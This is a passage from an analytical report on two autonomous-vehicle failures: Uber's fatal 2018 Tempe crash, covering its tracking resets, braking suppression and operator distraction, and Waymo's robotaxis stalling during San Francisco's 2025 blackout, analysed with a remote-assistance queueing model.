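A tracker that resets has much less to work with. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each measured position has a typical error of one foot. If the tracker estimates speed from the oldest and newest positions it holds, the typical error of that estimate is

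speed error = √2 ÷ (time between the two positions)

| Seconds before impact | Error with all positions kept | Error after resets |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 0.8 feet per second | 4.7 feet per second |
| 2.5 | 0.5 feet per second | 14 feet per second |
| 1.2 | 0.3 feet per second | No estimate possible |

The tracker's estimate of the pedestrian's speed improves as she approaches if it keeps all her positions. If it resets, the error at 2.5 seconds is more than twice her walking speed because the tracker has only 0.1 seconds of movement to measure.

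An earlier prediction would also have let the car stop without emergency braking. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g, and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Even within these limits, a car travelling at 44.8 mph can stop in about 138 feet, and at 3.9 seconds the car had 243 feet.

However, keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. The label stayed at bicycle from 2.6 seconds to 1.5 seconds before impact, while Herzberg walked about six feet sideways. The software had time to accumulate a new history, but its recorded prediction that she would travel along the left lane did not change. The goal it assigned to bicycles apparently outweighed the movement it had measured. The rule for unknown objects would also have caused trouble, since it treated them as stationary.

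### A second without emergency braking

The software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder or more suddenly than Uber's limits allowed. It then withheld the planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the suppression began.

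Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The 2018 preliminary report, as summarised in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, likewise attributes the lack of emergency braking to concern about erratic behaviour. The concern was reasonable, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded in autonomous mode over the previous year and a half. However, the NTSB does not link these collisions to false alarms.

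A simple model shows the trade-off. If p is the probability that a hazard is real, braking at once is better than never braking when

p × harm avoided > (1 − p) × harm from needless braking

If hitting a person is 50 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability of hitting someone, p, exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Waiting for more evidence can still be worthwhile if there is enough time. A one-second delay may be acceptable when five seconds remain, but in Tempe it used up most of the 1.2 seconds left before impact. A safer rule would have made the delay depend on the time available, or applied some braking while the software checked. A car could also stop whenever it is uncertain, but that approach caused problems for Waymo's robotaxis during the 2025 San Francisco blackout.

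Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the suppression began and 12 feet from her when it ended. Stopping within 73 feet would have required braking at about 0.85 g, which was above the software's limit but below the 0.92 g that police calculated the car could achieve on that road. Brakes take a moment to respond, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

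Removing the delay alone would have changed little. If the software could not prevent a collision within its braking limits, it was designed to sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. It also limited how quickly braking could increase, so going from no braking to the permitted maximum of 0.71 g took 1.4 seconds, longer than the time that remained. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph.

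### The operator, the Volvo's brakes and the company

The software's designers relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last long glance lasted from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

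The Board called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had reduced the crew from two people to one.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which might have helped, whenever its software was driving. It did this to avoid conflicts between the two systems. Their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake controller had no rule for which command to prioritize if both systems sent braking commands. Language-model agents have the same problem when they receive conflicting instructions and have no rule for which takes precedence.

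Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are optimistic. But in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, using a moving dummy with a bicycle, the Volvo also either avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

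The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash by leaving the company without proper risk assessment or oversight of its operators. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving division had a technical safety team but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

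### A learned error or a written rule

The crash meets the first condition for prioritization collapse, which is that the task was solvable. Uber ran the sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The sensors had supplied enough information, but the original software did not rank her as a hazard until it was too late to stop within the software's limits.

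Herzberg walked steadily across the road, and most of the change came from the software's own labels. The failure did not come from having too many objects to track. Engineers distinguish uncertainty about whether an object exists, what it is, and where it is going. The sensor data was strong evidence that something was there, but what it was remained uncertain, and the reset rule turned this into uncertainty about where it was going. That part of the failure fits the description of prioritization collapse well.

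The rest fits less well. A system that wrongly assumes every bicycle will follow its lane can misjudge someone pushing one across the road even if the label never changes. Uber could have separated the two causes by replaying the crash data with only the reset rule removed, then with only the assumptions about goals corrected. Its published simulation cannot separate them because the newer software included both changes and others, and also recognised the victim as a pedestrian.

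The unstable labels may have come from training, since developers usually train such classifiers on examples. But engineers wrote the rules that discarded the pedestrian's tracking history, treated unknown objects as stationary and delayed the braking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* blames a cascade of poor design decisions. It also reports that the software could label someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. If so, the wrong labels also resulted from the design.

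The NTSB's report is unclear about whether the software could recognize pedestrians outside crosswalks. In one passage, the NTSB says the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. In its later analysis, it says the software could identify pedestrians elsewhere but would not assign them the goal of crossing. Either way, Uber had failed to account for jaywalking, which was foreseeable. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

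### What Uber changed and what standards ask for

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and could predict that pedestrians would cross anywhere. Uber had removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It had also quadrupled the limit on how suddenly the car could brake. By the same rough calculation as before, the new limit would have reduced the impact speed at Tempe to between 20 and 25 mph, even if braking had begun only 1.2 seconds before impact.

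Volvo's safety systems now stayed on, with rules for which braking command took priority. Two people sat in each car, and a camera alerted them if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. These results are weak evidence of how often the new software would brake needlessly at 45 mph in more varied traffic.

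A conventional check for faulty components would have missed the problem, because the driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the night of the crash. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the later standard ISO 21448 more generally covers hazards that arise when a function is inadequate for its task, as well as those from foreseeable misuse. The paper warns that developers often exempt AI components from this kind of evaluation because an earlier analysis rated them as not safety-critical, although errors in perception can still create hazards.

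Another standard, UL 4600, grew out of an event held a month after the crash, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. It requires developers to make a safety case, a structured argument that their vehicle is acceptably safe. UL's *Intent and key principles* says the standard prescribes the topics this argument must cover, including risk analysis and the validation of autonomous functions. Developers must consider every required element, according to the scope published by GlobalSpec. For a system like Uber's, a convincing argument would have to show that the car still responds in time when an object's label keeps changing.

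## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in the streets. Unlike Uber's car in Tempe, which kept going while its software was unsure what was ahead, Waymo's cars stopped when they were unsure and waited for a person to confirm that they could proceed. Waiting for confirmation works well for a single car, but that evening requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stalled cars blocked fire crews, buses and an ambulance. The backlog probably explains most of the failure, though there is some evidence that urgent requests were not answered first.

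### From noon to evening

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, so they halt and take turns with other traffic. In some cases the software also requests confirmation from Remote Assistance, a team of people who answer queries from the cars, that it is safe to cross. The car waits until someone replies. Waymo (2026) described this rule in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services.

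The timeline combines Waymo's filing with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also gives the views of the city's emergency, fire and police departments. The mayor's text messages come from Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic signals are already dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
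| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew to reach the burning substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
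| 5:32 pm | Firefighters leave for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call the hotline about a Waymo car that is blocking Grant Avenue completely |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about the same street |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold about Grant Avenue |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
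| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Reports of stalled robotaxis reach their peak |
| 8:24 pm | The chief executive texts the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

### What each side counted

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that, by the commission's definition, the car could not end without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone retrieved it after the rest. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post the company published three days after the blackout began.

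Waymo cautions that not all the stops concerned dark signals. Some may have resulted from congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or ordinary delays, such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than 23 stops for every 100 crossings. Several accounts of the blackout wrongly counted each stop as a separate stalled robotaxi, for a total of more than 1,500. There were only 829 vehicles, with an average of about two stops each.

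The city's transport agency, SFMTA, found 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one robotaxi. In seven incidents, stalled Waymo cars blocked the city's buses or trams, in one case for 41 minutes. The city considers these numbers too low because its staff put their main duties before record-keeping. It documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved robotaxis themselves, while Waymo knew of two.

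Emergency dispatchers also had to spend time on Waymo while receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm they made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total. They spent most of that time waiting, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. As in London in 1992, people had to call again about emergencies they had already reported, which added to the dispatchers' work.

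The two sets of figures are compatible, because a fleet can resolve 96% of its stops and still do serious harm if a few of the others block a fire engine. The percentage also doesn't account for how long each stop lasted, so a car that drove on after fifty minutes counts as resolved just like one that drove on after three.

### Why the line of waiting cars grows

A simple model can illustrate how a fleet might keep running for hours and then stall. Its numbers are invented because Waymo has not published how many requests arrived or how many people were answering them.

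Suppose 400 robotaxis are on the road and 20 people answer their requests. Each answer takes a minute, so the team can handle 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car needs help once in every 40 minutes of driving. About 10 requests arrive each minute, and almost every car gets an immediate reply. In a blackout each car needs help once in every 10 minutes, so 40 requests arrive each minute and the backlog begins to grow:

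growth of backlog = requests arriving − requests answered = 40 − 20 = 20 cars per minute

The change is sudden because the team has a fixed limit. If requests rose from 10 to 18 a minute, the average wait would still be only about 15 seconds. Above 20 a minute, the line would keep growing until requests slowed or the team could handle more of them. This would fit Waymo's account of a quiet early afternoon followed by a surge, although the car at the substation was already in the way at 2:20 pm.

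At 20 cars a minute, 1,200 cars would be stuck after an hour, which is three times the whole fleet. The growth must therefore slow down, and it does so because a waiting car sends no new requests. The line settles when the cars still moving send only as many requests as the team can answer:

cars held up = cars on the road − (answers per minute × minutes of driving between requests)

Here, 400 − (20 × 10) = 200 cars are stuck at any moment, which is half the fleet. Each car alternates between ten minutes of driving and ten minutes of standing still. Delays may be worse on real streets, since a stuck car can hold up others that don't need help.

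### One cause for every car

An operator could watch such a fleet for months without noticing the danger. If the 400 cars run into problems independently, more than 20 will request help in the same minute only about once every 700 minutes, and the team will catch up almost immediately.

A larger fleet can run with fewer staff per car on ordinary days, but this saving makes a blackout harder to handle. With 4,000 cars, about 100 requests arrive in an ordinary minute, and the number exceeds 130 about as rarely as it exceeded 20 with the small fleet. The operator could therefore employ 130 people instead of 200 and give the same service, because independent surges tend to cancel out. In a blackout, all the cars have difficulties at once, so the surges don't cancel out. Requests rise to 400 a minute, about three times what 130 people can answer, whereas the small fleet's requests were only twice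 its limit.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43. Most cars need no help most of the time, so the ratio alone doesn't show that the team was too small. Waymo's product director Chinmay Jain said that the company can make more operators available when demand rises, but on 20 December it evidently did not do so fast enough.

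### Answering the most harmful stops first

The same model shows how much each possible remedy would achieve.

| Change to the invented fleet | Cars held up once the line settles |
|---|---|
| No change | 200 |
| Staff answer the most harmful stops first | 200 |
| Ten more people answer requests | 100 |
| Each car needs help every 15 minutes instead of every 10 | 100 |
| The operator takes 150 cars off the road | 50 |

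Answering requests in a better order changes which cars are left waiting, but not how many. Suppose 200 cars are in line, ten of them are blocking emergency vehicles, and no further requests arrive. The team releases 20 cars a minute. If it answers requests in order of arrival and the ten are scattered through the line, they wait 5.5 minutes on average, the same as the other cars. If it answers the ten first, they wait one minute and the others wait 5.7 minutes on average. The average over all the cars is still 5.5 minutes. But if a minute of blocking an ambulance does 100 times as much harm as any other minute of delay, the total harm falls by about two thirds.

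This requires the team to know which ten cars matter. A car's request may not show that a fire engine is behind it, so that information has to come from elsewhere. San Francisco was already providing it through hotline calls and messages to avoid the area around Grant Avenue. The method also fails if urgent requests alone exceed the team's limit, as they might after an earthquake.

Deciding which car to help first is even harder when cars block one another. A resident of the Mission District told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. If five cars are in a row and the front one sent its request last, answering the other four first frees none of them. The front car should be helped first, even though its own delay is no more harmful than the others'.

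### An old rule, late management or poor triage

Waymo said in its blog post that it had introduced the checks that made its cars request confirmation as a precaution in its early days, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to a larger fleet. By this account, the cars could mostly cross without help but requested it too often. The 7,000 crossings give this some support, though Waymo has not said how many of them needed confirmation.

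Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He told Fortune that the incident was an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many robotaxis at once, and that the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

The timeline largely supports him. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge in requests and about six hours after the first signals went dark. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Sam Cooper, the company's program manager for incident response, explained the delay at a public hearing. Waymo did not immediately cancel the trips in progress because its practice is to get passengers to their destinations safely. The company had also relied on the utility's estimates of when power would return, which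 were too optimistic.

The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency centre was active, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. A rule about dark signals presumably can't explain that failure. To help on 20 December, Waymo would have had to suspend the service well before it did, since reports peaked in the two hours after the service stopped, when cars already on the road still had to get off it.

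In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before Waymo published its account, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offered a third diagnosis as speculation. He had noticed that companies in the industry often lack good systems for assessing, ordering and assigning requests when there are too many, and warned that this could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. He also noted images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them may require releasing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

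Smith also questions whether stopping was an acceptable fallback. SAE J3016, the industry's standard for levels of automation, uses "minimal risk condition" for the safe state that a car should reach when it cannot continue. Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for that state. If a car simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he says, it arguably belongs at level 3, where the system relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, where it must handle such situations itself.

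These diagnoses are compatible, and each concerns a different part of the model. Waymo's is about how often each car needs help, and Koopman's is about the number of cars and staff. Only Smith's is about prioritization, meaning the order in which staff answer requests. With a log of every request, an analyst could simulate the evening with the same staff and a better order. The harm avoided in the simulation would be attributable to prioritization collapse, and the rest to a lack of capacity.

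Waymo has not released such a log, so the evidence about ranking is indirect. The strongest is the call about Grant Avenue, when dispatchers had identified a car that was blocking the response to a fire and still had to wait on hold. Waymo also told the March hearing that it was creating a "triage-type" system for prioritizing operational problems, according to a summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. This suggests that its earlier method was inadequate, but doesn't show by how much.

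### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there then send fewer requests about signals. In the invented fleet, if each car needed help every 20 minutes instead of every 10, the fleet would send at most 20 requests a minute, just within the team's limit, without extra staff. The marking relies on someone recognising the blackout promptly, and it will do little when the requests share a cause other than dark signals.

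San Francisco's supervisors questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. Its representatives apologised, and reported better staffing for major incidents and more training for hotline staff. But they did not say how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic or how many extra staff Waymo had hired. The emergency and fire departments wanted their avoid-the-area messages to feed directly into Waymo's software, but Cooper could not commit to this. The messages would give the software some of the information it needs to rank stalled cars by the harm they cause.

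Supervisors also objected that some of the remote operators work in the Philippines. Jain answered that their location had made no difference in the blackout. This is consistent with the waiting-line model, since a distant team can answer as many requests per minute as a local one while its connections work. If a disaster cut those connections, though, a team of any size would be useless. Smith raised this possibility but had not asked Waymo whether it had backup channels.

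### Proposals for the next emergency

Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's current rulemaking needed to address. San Francisco disagreed and asked the state to require every robotaxi company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it, rehearse it with them, and update it as the fleet or service area grows. The city argued that the risk to the whole system rises with the number of vehicles.

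The city also wants the number, duration and location of stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported from a hearing in January that Waymo was withholding even the number as a possible trade secret. Waymo disclosed it three weeks later. Without the locations, the city can't tell which stops were near fire stations or on bus routes, and planners need this to decide which cars should move first.

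Koopman said regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report. In the same report, Missy Cummings, who has also studied why military recognition software is brittle, called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations after a catastrophic failure. Backup staff who sit idle most days are expensive, so a company has little reason to provide them unless a rule requires it. Taking cars off the road early is cheaper, but it removes transport that people may need to evacuate.

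AB 1777, a 2024 California law, requires robotaxi companies to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026. This gives emergency callers priority over other work. It does not ensure that the operator can then move the car, and firefighters told the March hearing that remote staff sometimes could not.

### Fireworks, roadworks and floods

No comparable blackout appears to have tested Waymo's fixes since then, but other events have strained many of its cars at once. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of them got stuck in heavy traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of power and had to wait for tow trucks, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Marking a region as blacked out could not have prevented this, because the problem was heavy traffic and drained batteries,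 not dark traffic signals.

The strictest regulatory action came on 11 November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the ban to repeated entries into active construction zones and an attempt to pass police cars that were holding back traffic, not to the blackout.

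An earlier recall over construction zones is more relevant to prioritization. According to the recall filing, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), cars might enter these zones because of "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the zone, or both. Only the first cause is a prioritization error, and it would count as a collapse only with evidence of overload, conflict or rapid change. The filing describes a fault inside each car, which could occur with a single robotaxi on the road.

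A week after the freeway order, heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* reports that Waymo had tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at about 11 am. Even so, at least one car blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere. The smaller fleet may have limited the trouble, but the flooding and the surge of requests during the blackout were too different to compare by the number of stalled cars.

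On 23 November, Waymo and the mayor announced that the company would pause rides in the Bay Area before the next storm arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). This pause was to begin earlier than the suspension Koopman had called for during the blackout, which would have started at the first sign of trouble. Waymo could plan the pause because the storm was forecast, whereas an earthquake would strike with the whole fleet still on the road.
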